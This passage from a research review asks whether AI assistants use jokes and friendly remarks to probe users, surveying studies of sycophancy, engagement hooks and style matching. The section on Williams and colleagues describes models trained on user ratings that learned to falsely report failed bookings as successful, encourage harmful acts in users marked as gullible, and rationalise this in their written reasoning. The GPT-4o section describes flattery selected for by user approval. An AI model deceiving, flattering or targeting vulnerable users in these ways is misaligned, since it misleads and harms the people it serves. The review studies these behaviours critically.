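Few published projects have gone further. The curiosity-reward experiments scored whole conversations, but with simulated users. Han and colleagues name retention (whether users keep coming back) as a future target, but warn that signals so distant from any particular reply are much harder to predict. A company can select for retention without training on it by releasing whichever version of a model brings more people back. OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025.

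### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and the company began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first official explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

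In its longer account, OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releases, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Managers decided to release it based on the users' response. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision and says that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when A/B tests look good.

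*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the choice in more detail. Engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that people preferred answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but lost the argument. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic.

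User preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before this update. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this training did hardly any better on internal tests of science and reasoning, which suggests that users often chose answers for their manner. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

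Some users missed GPT-4o's manner after newer models replaced it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered their liking for the model's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose among several tones. The company also still cared how often people came back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company tracks whether people return because it is a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

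An unearned compliment is a social bid, so the episode supports the idea that user approval can make bids more common. It is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment because several things changed at once, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. HH's replies also encouraged people to keep talking, whereas replies from the models trained on hearts included goodbyes. This is probably because the companies used different signals. People tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, while OpenAI also looked at whether users returned the next day.

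Nothing in these accounts suggests that the flattery was a test. A model testing users with flattery should have flattered them less if they reacted coldly, but neither OpenAI nor the Times reports whether HH did so. The flattery users complained about sounds more like a style HH used with everyone.

### Learning which users to exploit

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. The main demonstration is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used small models that are now long out of date, mostly Llama-3-8B. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then retrained the model, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the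 process.

They did this in four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful. The model learned to give it to them.
- Users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, table or event, but the booking tool always failed, and the users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of it ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").
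- Other users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users with political opinions asked leading questions, and the model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The original model had gone through safety training and rarely did any of these things, but the harmful behavior appeared after only a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

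In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable, meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. The other users preferred sound advice. The model saw notes about each user that described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behavior while treating nearly everyone else properly. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

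The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely gave openly harmful motives, but it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. The training had not involved any written reasoning, so the model had not been directly rewarded for these justifications. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". Likewise, if a model writes that a joke will put the user at ease, this may be a good-sounding reason for a habit that training strengthened because it earned approval.

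The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them.

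The behavior in the main experiments doesn't amount to probing. The notes already identified the gullible users, so the model had no need to find out who they were. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not make the model clearly more harmful than training on shorter conversations did. They attribute these results to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over long conversations.

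A follow-up experiment comes closer to answering the question. Half of the users were exploitable, but both groups opened with identical messages and the model had no notes about which users were which, so it could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with other users. In a similar test, where the opening messages contained only faint clues, the model had difficulty telling the users apart in one turn but not in two.

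So the model learned to use what people revealed as they talked. It could also have learned to probe, because every reply in a highly rated conversation counted as a good example, including an opening reply that helped only later. But the results would look the same if the model had written an ordinary first reply and then adjusted to the user's response (reactive adaptation). To tell the two apart, researchers could train one model on ratings of whole conversations and another on ratings of single replies, then compare how they open a conversation with a stranger. If the first model's openings drew out more revealing answers, training would have taught it to probe.

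In another variation, the only difference between the groups was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes described exploitable users as gullible.

### Friendliness without a plan

A model can learn to be friendly to users who like it without working out who they are during a conversation. Suppose an assistant jokes in 10 percent of its replies, whether a user's messages are chatty or curt. Both kinds of user give a heart to 1 plain reply in 1,000, but chatty users give one to 3 jokes in 1,000 and curt users to 1 joke in 3,000. The developers then train the model on all the replies with hearts, so that it writes more replies like them in similar conversations.

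In a million replies to chatty users, 100,000 jokes earn 300 hearts and 900,000 plain replies earn 900. Jokes therefore make up a quarter of the examples from chatty conversations, and after retraining the model jokes in about a quarter of its replies to such users. In general, if *p* is the share of replies with jokes, and *a*_J and *a*_P are the chances that a joke and a plain reply get a heart, the share after one round is

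*p*′ = *p* · *a*_J / (*p* · *a*_J + (1 − *p*) · *a*_P)

With chatty users, the share rises from 10 percent to 25, 50, 75 and then 90 percent over four rounds. With curt users, it falls to 3.6, 1.2, 0.4 and then 0.1 percent. Real training is less regular, but it moves the share in the same direction for each group.

The assistant now seems to joke with the right users, although it didn't consider whether to joke in any of the conversations it learned from. The selection happened when the developers pooled the replies.

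The clue that separates the two groups could equally be the user's response to an earlier joke. If users who reply "Ha" give more hearts to a second joke, and users who reply "Fixed" give fewer, training will teach the model to keep joking after "Ha" and stop after "Fixed". This would produce both versions of the spreadsheet conversation, even if the developers only ever scored single replies. An assistant that stops joking after a rebuff may therefore have learned only which replies users like after which messages.

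The same process can produce probing if the developers select whole conversations. Suppose an opening joke earns half as many hearts as a plain opening, but conversations that begin with one earn 40 percent more hearts in total because the user's reaction helps the assistant write better replies later. Over four rounds, scoring single replies reduces the share of openings with a joke from 10 percent to 0.7 percent, while scoring whole conversations raises it to about 30 percent. The assistant still wouldn't need a plan, but its opening joke would count as a probe because it spread partly as a result of what users' reactions revealed. A researcher would have to rule out the simpler explanation that an opening joke puts people in a good mood and makes them more generous with hearts for the rest of the conversation.

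A/B tests compare entire versions of a model, and they can measure whether people return days later, which is a longer period than any reward in Meta's or OpenAI's published training covers. If one version happened to open with jokes that helped it adapt to people, and this brought more of them back, the company would probably release that version. But each test chooses among only a handful of versions that differ in many ways, so testing could preserve a habit of probing that arose some other way but is unlikely to create one.

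## Laboratory tests of how models adjust to a user's replies

An assistant that tests a user with a joke has to notice how the user reacts and adjust its writing in response. Laboratory tests show that language models can do both. This doesn't prove that they probe, because an assistant that jokes out of habit and then adjusts to the user's tone (reactive adaptation) does the same two things. There is hardly any evidence about why models joke.

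### Copying the user's style

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's way of speaking, which linguists call *linguistic convergence*. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, looked for it in sixteen open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Half had been trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models further trained to follow instructions. The researchers took two-person dialogues from English learners' exercises, film scripts and radio interviews, and had each model take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn on.

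They compared each of the model's lines with the other speaker's previous line. For length, the score was

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lines. If a user writes "Fixed. Totals are off now," which is five words, a five-word answer scores 1 and a 45-word answer scores 0.2. Other scores covered vocabulary, names and common function words such as pronouns.

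Blevins and colleagues compared the models' replies with random lines from other conversations in the same collection and with what the original speakers had said at the same point. Testing sixteen models on three collections gave 48 comparisons per measure. The models matched the length of the previous line significantly better than the random lines did in 81 percent of comparisons, and significantly better than the human speakers did in 62.5 percent. For vocabulary, the figures were 85 and 79 percent.

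Models often copy more than people do, although some of this copying is only apparent. One Llama model seldom used quantifiers such as "some". Only 27 percent of the lines it was answering contained one, so leaving quantifiers out looked like copying.

On most measures, models trained to follow instructions copied less than the versions that had only learned to predict text. Blevins and colleagues therefore suspect that convergence comes from learning to continue a document in a consistent style and has no social purpose. This could explain the curt version of the spreadsheet conversation, where a terse message gets a terse answer that leaves little room for a joke.

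On most measures, the model's first line also resembled the earlier lines of the speaker it had replaced more than those of the other speaker. An assistant may therefore make a second joke partly because its first is in the transcript, regardless of how the user reacted. The models are small and old, and film dialogue differs from requests for help, but any test of probing must account for both kinds of copying.

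### How long a personal remark matters

Style matching concerns the last message or two, but *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) examined whether what a user said much earlier still affects the model's replies. The researchers planned a path for each conversation, which set how personal the user would be at each turn on a scale from 1 (public facts, such as what the user is working on) to 4 (emotional vulnerability, such as feeling like a fraud). One language model wrote the user's messages, and another checked that they were as personal as planned. Each path was run 126 times with each model, three times for every combination of seven kinds of vulnerability and six topics.

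The researchers then sent matched messages to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, after different earlier conversations. In one comparison, the user had either opened up gradually or been deeply personal from the start. Each model scored the other three models' replies on 26 behaviors. The earlier conversation made a significant difference in 119 of 832 comparisons, or 14 percent.

The earlier conversation most often affected whether the model accepted the user's own account. In one example, the user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the user had opened up gradually, but called it a "shield" against what the user was really feeling when the user had been deeply personal throughout.

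The total amount of personal talk seemed to matter more than any single revelation. Changing how personal the most personal message was, while keeping the total the same, affected at most 8 of 416 comparisons. Changing both the depth and the number of personal messages affected 85 of those comparisons. This looks more like gradual adjustment to the mood of a conversation than a test that one reply can settle. However, the users weren't responding to a joke or friendly remark from the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a user's reaction to a joke affects the model.

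The effects also outlasted the personal talk. In another path, the user became very personal, then made only shallow remarks for four turns. At the most personal point, 38 combinations of model and behavior differed from their results in conversations that stayed shallow. Four turns later, 30 still did, and the median difference was 58 percent of its original size. One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and later mentioned needing to find the instructions for a project. The model advised stopping if the search set off another attack.

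Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. The models differed most consistently from the people when users became less personal. In those cases, all eight models changed how readily they accepted the user's account in a significantly different way from the human supporters, compared with three models when users opened up. For agreeing with the user, seven models differed significantly in how they changed when users became less personal, compared with two when users opened up.

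In one conversation, GPT-4.1 answered a remark about a tight budget with practical encouragement. When the user mentioned the budget again after a very personal stretch, the model consoled them. In another conversation, a human supporter reassured the user, then asked for their test score, and reassured them again only after some self-criticism.

Stepping back is the closest thing in this experiment to a curt reply to a joke. An assistant that tests how receptive people are has to notice when they cool off as well as when they warm up, and these results suggest that models handle cooling off less like people do. The results don't show that models are always too slow to change, because the statistics count any difference in how behavior changes over a conversation. Kwok and colleagues also didn't ask users whether they would find the lingering concern attentive or tiresome.

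*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models became more sycophantic when they were told about a user's recent emotional state, either in their instructions or in an earlier exchange. A user's warm reply to an assistant's joke or friendly remark might therefore affect the accuracy of later answers as well as their tone.

### Does the assistant lead or follow?

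If assistants draw people into friendlier conversation, users should respond when the assistant's manner changes. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, using 23,400 simulated conversations of up to ten exchanges in which language models played both user and assistant. They measured how often each side treated the assistant as having a mind. For the simulated user, this included asking "What do you think?" or confiding a secret.

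The assistant was neutral, "prosocial" (told to encourage the user's independence) or sycophantic (told to put the user's comfort first). The opening messages came from EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark that tests whether assistants encourage intimacy and dependence.

Users treated the assistant as having a mind in about 34 percent of their messages, and the assistant's style barely changed this share. Compared with the neutral style, the sycophantic style raised it by 1.0 percentage point and the prosocial style left it unchanged. The instructions did affect the assistants, since the sycophantic ones presented themselves as having a mind 15.2 percentage points more often.

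The assistants adapted to the users more than the users adapted to them. An assistant was 10.9 points more likely to present itself as having a mind if the user had just treated it that way, while a user was only 2.1 points more likely to treat the assistant as having a mind if it had just presented itself that way. Part of this gap probably arises because questions like "What do you think?" invite replies beginning "I think". Even so, the pattern matches what reactive adaptation predicts, and it gives no sign that assistants were leading users into a more personal relationship.

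The weakness is that the users were simulated. The share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind ranged from 17.8 to 52.9 percent depending on which model played the user. Telling the simulated user to be anxious about close relationships raised the share by 24.0 percentage points with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the user, but by 1.6 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Yan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones. A model told to play a character may keep playing it whatever the assistant does.

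Real people notice an assistant's manner. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had 1,101 people chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. People rated the version with more humanlike behavior 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness, and the other 3.25. This is a reason not to assume that people would be as indifferent as Yan's simulated users, although a rating after the chat doesn't show whether people wrote differently during it.

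That study mainly introduced AnthroBench, a test of how often assistants behave in humanlike ways. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 960 simulated five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024 and checked every reply for 14 behaviors. Language models judged 13 of these, and the researchers measured the other, use of first-person pronouns, by counting. Relationship-building, such as expressing empathy or validating the user's feelings, was the most common kind of behavior. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn.

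A model that never adjusts could produce the same result as one that warms up. Suppose a behavior has a 20 percent chance of appearing in every reply, whatever the user writes. It then appears at least once in 67 percent of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.8⁵), but in the first reply in only 20 percent. About 70 percent of first appearances would therefore come after the first turn. To show that models warm up, researchers would need to find that the chance of the behavior in each reply rises from turn to turn.

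A second, more informative result is that when a reply contained humanlike behavior, the next reply was more likely to contain some too. The link was strong for rare behaviors, such as claiming to have a body, and weaker for relationship-building, which was common. One friendly remark may make the next more likely, perhaps because the model copies its own earlier style. But the researchers did not insert the first remark at random, so both remarks could be responses to a user who keeps talking about loneliness.

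### Fitting jokes to the user

Most of these tests measure warmth or style. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) also scored humor in *LikeBench*. They wrote 50 detailed user profiles, which included each user's taste in jokes, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the users over ten sessions of five turns. The assistants couldn't see the profiles and had to learn about the users from the conversation. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including whether any humor suited the user.

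Humor had the lowest average of the seven, 3.40 across five models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 3.79 each. Rahman and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 tended to "warm up" and add jokes as a session went on, even when the user's profile indicated a dislike of humor.

An assistant that was learning from its jokes, or merely adapting to users' replies, should have made fewer jokes with these users. A trained habit of growing friendlier over time explains the pattern better. The simulated users may not have made their dislike clear. Rahman and colleagues also point out that a real person might come to enjoy the jokes, but the simulated users' profiles never changed.

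All five models got better at suiting their users over the first three sessions, but their scores then fell as the conversations became more complicated. Over all ten sessions, the trend was flat for GPT-5 and slightly downward for the other four.

In another test, the models updated a short summary of the user's preferences after every turn, including whether the user liked humor. GPT-5's overall score rose from 3.94 to 4.06 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 3.83 to 3.91, while the other three models didn't improve. The two best models had evidently not been making full use of what users had already revealed. This counts against the idea that they joke to learn about users, although newer models may do better.

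### Looking inside the model

Researchers can't determine from behavior alone why a model makes a joke, but they could look for the reason in its internal activity. Several have studied how models represent their users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activity inside Llama-2-Chat, an early Meta chatbot. (Researchers call such classifiers "probes", but they test the model, not the user.) The best classifiers were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that the chatbot has an internal "user model".

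Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the classifiers' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the chatbot has an internal picture of the user. Garg guessed the same characteristics correctly 92 to 98 percent of the time from short sequences of text in the conversations, without looking inside the chatbot. The conversations were role-played, with instructions to make the characteristic show, so the wording revealed it.

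Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a second experiment, in which altering the chatbot's internal activity changed its answers. They shifted the activity towards, for example, a user of high or low social status, and asked 30 questions per characteristic. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user in 93 to 100 percent of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its activity was shifted towards low status, it said that there were no direct flights. Internal information about a user can therefore affect the model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the model tries to obtain such information.

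Newer work has found internal activity that responds to a user's mood. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion, then averaged its activity as it processed the stories. The patterns respond to meaning as well as wording. They changed when the Tylenol dose in a user's message about back pain went from safe to dangerous, though the rest of the message stayed the same.

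The researchers measured this just before the model began its reply, and found that such patterns influence what it writes, including how sycophantic it is. The patterns reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They don't by themselves track how any one person feels over time, although the model can use earlier parts of the conversation. This would be enough for a model to adapt to a user's reactions, but testing how receptive a user is also requires something that makes the model try to draw out a reaction it hasn't yet received.

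None of these studies looked for a pattern that represents uncertainty about whether this user likes jokes. Such a pattern would be better evidence if it grew stronger before an opening joke and suppressing it made such jokes rarer, because the uncertainty would then be part of the reason for the joke.

It is easier to tell whether an assistant is testing a user when its designers built it to do so. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps an estimate of what the user needs, drafts several replies and ranks them. Depending on the phase of the conversation, it picks a reply either to learn more or to use what it has learned. Readers can tell from the design which replies are tests, which they can't do with ordinary assistants because those have no labeled step of this kind.

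A model can also become better at understanding users without learning to test them. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy a teacher that had access to a simulated user's beliefs, goals and feelings. The trained models didn't have this access, but they became 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points better at writing replies that followed a user's preferences. Because the teacher already had information about what the user wanted, its replies are unlikely to have taught the models to probe for it.

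### Can written reasoning reveal a motive?

None of these studies reports an ordinary assistant writing in its reasoning that a joke would help it gauge the user. Such a remark would be worth investigating, but it might not be *faithful*, meaning it might not reflect what actually led to the joke.

Chen and colleagues warn that models asked to explain their own output often give convincing but false reasons. Reasoning written before the answer can also mislead, as when models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings justified harmful advice as good for the user. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning reduced sycophancy in some cases but masked or increased it in others. A model may also have been trained on many accounts of people breaking the ice with a joke, and may give that as its reason for a joke it would have made anyway.

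The absence of such a remark proves little either. If training has strengthened a habit of opening with jokes because users' reactions were useful, the model can follow the habit without mentioning it. Users also can't rely on the final answer to reveal what was in the reasoning, since *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a gap between the two in open-weight models.

Researchers can check a model's stated reason for joking by changing it. They could delete the sentence about learning the user's taste, or replace it with "I already know that this person likes jokes", and let the model continue. If it jokes just as often, the sentence probably wasn't the reason.

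### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could learn more by randomly varying how long the user suggests the conversation will be and how the user reacts to the first joke. The first part of the experiment would measure only the model's opening answer. Every conversation would begin with the same spreadsheet problem, but half of the users would add "Just this one question today" and the other half "I have about twenty of these to get through". In some conversations the model would also get a saved note that the user enjoys jokes, in others a note that the user dislikes them, and in the rest no note.

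If the model jokes to learn about the user, it should open with more jokes when it expects twenty questions, but only if it has no note that the user enjoys jokes. A model that imitates sociable people could also joke more in long conversations, but it would probably do so even with the note.

In the second part, the experimenter would insert the same opening joke into every transcript as the assistant's first answer. Otherwise the comparison would include only conversations in which the model joked on its own, and those may differ in other ways. The experimenter would then randomly assign a playful, curt or neutral user reply and keep the later questions identical. Judges who don't know which version they are reading would count the social bids in each later answer.

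| Explanation | Opening jokes if the user expects to ask 20 questions | Later jokes after a curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained style | No change | No change |
| Reactive adaptation | No change | Fewer |
| Imitation of sociable people | More, even if the user's taste is known | Probably fewer |
| Probing | More, but only if the user's taste is unknown | Fewer |

A curt reply therefore does little to identify probing. The neutral reply, "Thanks. Totals are off now", is more useful because it leaves unclear whether the user liked the joke. A model that is probing has reason to try again if eighteen more questions are coming, but not if the next answer is the last. If the model is instead adapting reactively, its second answer should contain about as many jokes in either case.

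A fourth reply would show whether the model is only copying the user's style or inferring their taste in jokes. The reply could be "On my phone, can't type much. Totals are off now," which is short for a reason unrelated to jokes. A model that only copies style should become terse anyway, while one that infers taste should treat the message as weak evidence and may joke again later. The judges should also account for answer length, since shorter answers have less room for jokes.

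The experiment would be cheap to run. If the model opened with a joke in 10 percent of short conversations and 15 percent of long ones, about 700 conversations of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would also avoid the main weakness of the existing tests, which rely on a model to predict how a person would react. Here the user's messages are fixed in advance and could come from real people.

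If the model joked more when it expected to use what it learned, that would be good evidence of probing, but it wouldn't show whether the model worked out the strategy during the conversation or acquired the habit in training. Repeating the experiment on copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training would show when the behavior first appeared.

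## What chat logs show

Logs of real conversations show assistants flattering users and adding remarks that keep a conversation going. But researchers have mostly studied casual chat, companion apps and people who came to harm. No one seems to have published counts of how often assistants joke, compliment users or ask personal questions while helping with an ordinary task.

### A search through three million conversations

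The largest search, in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), starts from a set of rules called the Social AI Design Code. The rules follow three principles. Chatbots should be open about not being human, should not manufacture intimacy or replace human relationships, and should not prolong conversations beyond what serves the user. The two rules most relevant here forbid flattery (praise the user didn't ask for) and engagement hooks. Users can override the rules, for example by asking for role-play.

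More than 30 psychologists contributed to the code, along with safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in cases where young users had died by suicide. Huang and colleagues don't claim that breaking a rule once harms anyone.

The researchers looked for violations in WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT. The users had agreed to anonymous recording in exchange for free access. About 1.4 million of the conversations were in English and not duplicates. A small language model picked out 560,969 whose opening message looked like casual chat, and stronger models narrowed these to 1,047 in which ChatGPT's first reply broke a rule. Removing near-duplicates and a few mislabeled messages left 322 opening messages.

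For more variety, the researchers had language models rewrite other messages that had nearly qualified, which brought the total to 969. Three older models then answered every message. If any of them broke a rule, the researchers added a check for that rule to the checks based on ChatGPT's original replies. This produced 3,147 checks, each testing whether a model breaks a particular rule when it answers a particular message.

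The benchmark came out in May 2026. Huang and colleagues have since added newer models, and it now covers 26. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, broke the rule in 67.3 percent of checks. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest rate, 13.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest, 19.2 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rule in 28.6 percent of checks.

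Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the replies, found flattery in 54 percent and engagement hooks in about 49 percent, averaged over all the models. The figure for hooks depends heavily on the judge, as GPT-5.4 found them in 79 percent of the same replies. The researchers compared both judges' verdicts with people's and tested whether slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict.

| | Flattery | Engagement hooks |
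|---|---|---|
| Rule broken, according to Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 49% |
| Two people agree | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agrees with people | 70% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 agrees with people | 65% | 57.5% |
| Verdict changes after slight rewording | 11% | 39% |

People agree with each other about hooks and mostly agree with Claude, so 49 percent is the better estimate. Both models are worse than people at judging when praise is excessive. The last row suggests that hooks depend a lot on how the user phrases a message, although some of the changes may be due to chance, since a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice to the same message.

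Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate barely changed with more reasoning, from 30.8 percent without extended reasoning to 30.9 percent with the largest allowance, while its rate for hooks fell slightly, from 36.3 to 34.1 percent. If the model were deciding during the conversation whether a friendly remark would be useful, more reasoning might have changed how often it made one. The small differences are more consistent with a trained style, though a model answering a single message has little reason to plan ahead.

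### Why these are not everyday rates

The benchmark checks a rule on a message only if at least one model had already broken that rule in reply to that message or, for some rewritten messages, a close variant. The 54 percent is therefore how often models flatter users whose messages are known to attract flattery. The benchmark's rates don't show how often people encounter flattery or hooks in general.

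The filter also selected for chitchat. It used a small model instructed to discard programming, editing, creative writing and requests for information, so it would almost certainly have discarded the spreadsheet question. About 80 percent of the remaining messages fall under personal development, small talk, leisure or spirituality. Friendly remarks made during ordinary tasks, which this question is about, are largely missing.

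None of the rules deals specifically with jokes. A friendly aside can count as a hook because the judge's instructions include warmth beyond what the user asked for. A personal question counts only if the judge classifies it as a way to prolong the conversation.

Other researchers could fill part of this gap. WildChat is public and still contains the roughly 880,000 English conversations that the first filter rejected, so they could use a similar series of models to search those for jokes and compliments. The results would describe older versions of ChatGPT, but the conversations would at least be with people who wanted something done.

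### Longer conversations

Huang and colleagues also collected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules but a later one didn't. They had 16 models answer each of the user's messages, leaving ChatGPT's earlier replies in place. Of the 15 models that had also taken the main test, 13 broke the rules in a larger share of checks than they had in that test. The share rose from 13.8 to 20.1 percent for Grok-4.7 and from 30.8 to 64.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

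This doesn't show that models become more familiar as a conversation goes on, because a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, and it wrote an average of 2.4 replies per conversation. If Grok-4.7 had a 13.8 percent chance of breaking a rule in each reply, independently of the others, it would fail about 30 percent of the checks, which is more than it actually failed. The same calculation gives 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which accounts for most of its increase. The rest could come from the researchers' choice of conversations in which ChatGPT later broke a rule.

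Hooks were the most common violation in ChatGPT's own replies, accounting for 126 of the 273 checks that came from the original conversations, against 67 for flattery. But the researchers selected conversations with a clean first reply, so their data can't show whether hooks really become more common later in a conversation, as they should if they are meant to keep people talking.

The test also reveals little about how a model uses a user's reaction. Each model saw users responding to ChatGPT's remarks, so it never had a chance to make a remark of its own and learn from the response.

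### Offers at the end of an answer

Assistants often end an answer by offering to do more. These offers are harder to classify than jokes. "Shall I check the other columns too?" may save the user time, but a question that only keeps the user talking is an engagement hook.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, count follow-up questions as a way of retaining users when the questions go beyond what the user needs to know. They tested models on 368 messages, which language models wrote using themes from 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship. In one message, a user tells the chatbot that nobody else truly understands them. Google's Gemma-3 thanked the user and asked whether anything was on their mind. All the models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. But messages like these invite an affectionate answer, so the results reveal little about what an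 assistant adds when a user asks for a formula.

The best evidence from everyday use is user complaints. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the update as a response to user feedback about tone and conversational flow, and notes that benchmarks don't always capture such problems. Later that month, the company changed the model again to reduce "teaser" endings. In the release notes, OpenAI promised fewer phrases such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe", according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Reddit users had called the endings annoying and designed to increase engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

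A teaser, such as an offer of three surprising facts, would be a poor test of whether a user is receptive to banter, because someone who answers "yes" may just want the facts. A user's reply to a plain offer of further help can be informative, but it mostly shows what the user wants done next.

The complaints also suggest that ChatGPT wasn't adjusting much to users who ignored its offers. If each offer had been a test, ChatGPT should have stopped making them to people who never accepted. Instead, OpenAI had to change the model for everyone. That looks like a trained habit, although any users for whom the offers did stop would have had no reason to complain. OpenAI didn't say in the release notes how common the teasers were before or after the change.

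Developers' usage studies mostly don't measure assistants' jokes or friendly remarks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people use it for things like emotional support, advice or companionship. This estimate is based on what users come for, so it wouldn't include a joke in the middle of a coding session.

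### Who sets the tone in companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. Logs of these conversations can show whether the user or the chatbot tends to become emotional first, but not how often bids for connection interrupt a task, because the conversations are meant to be social.

For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues gathered more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, including joy, love, anger and sadness. The chatbots tended to follow the user's emotions. When a user's message scored 0.1 higher for joy, the chatbot's next message scored about 0.03 higher on average. For anger, the increase was only about 0.01.

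Chu and colleagues also checked whether users' or chatbots' messages first scored above 0.5 for each of eight emotions, and users' messages did so first for seven. Sexual content followed a similar order. In the first turn of a screenshot, 674 users and 383 chatbots crossed the threshold for it, while in the second turn 295 users and 458 chatbots did. These results are consistent with reactive adaptation.

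The chatbots also had a style of their own, expressing more joy and optimism and less anger than the users they were talking to. Their most distinctive words included "smile" and "love", while the users' included "ok" and "bro". So the chatbots were warm by habit and adjusted in reaction to the user, which explains both findings.

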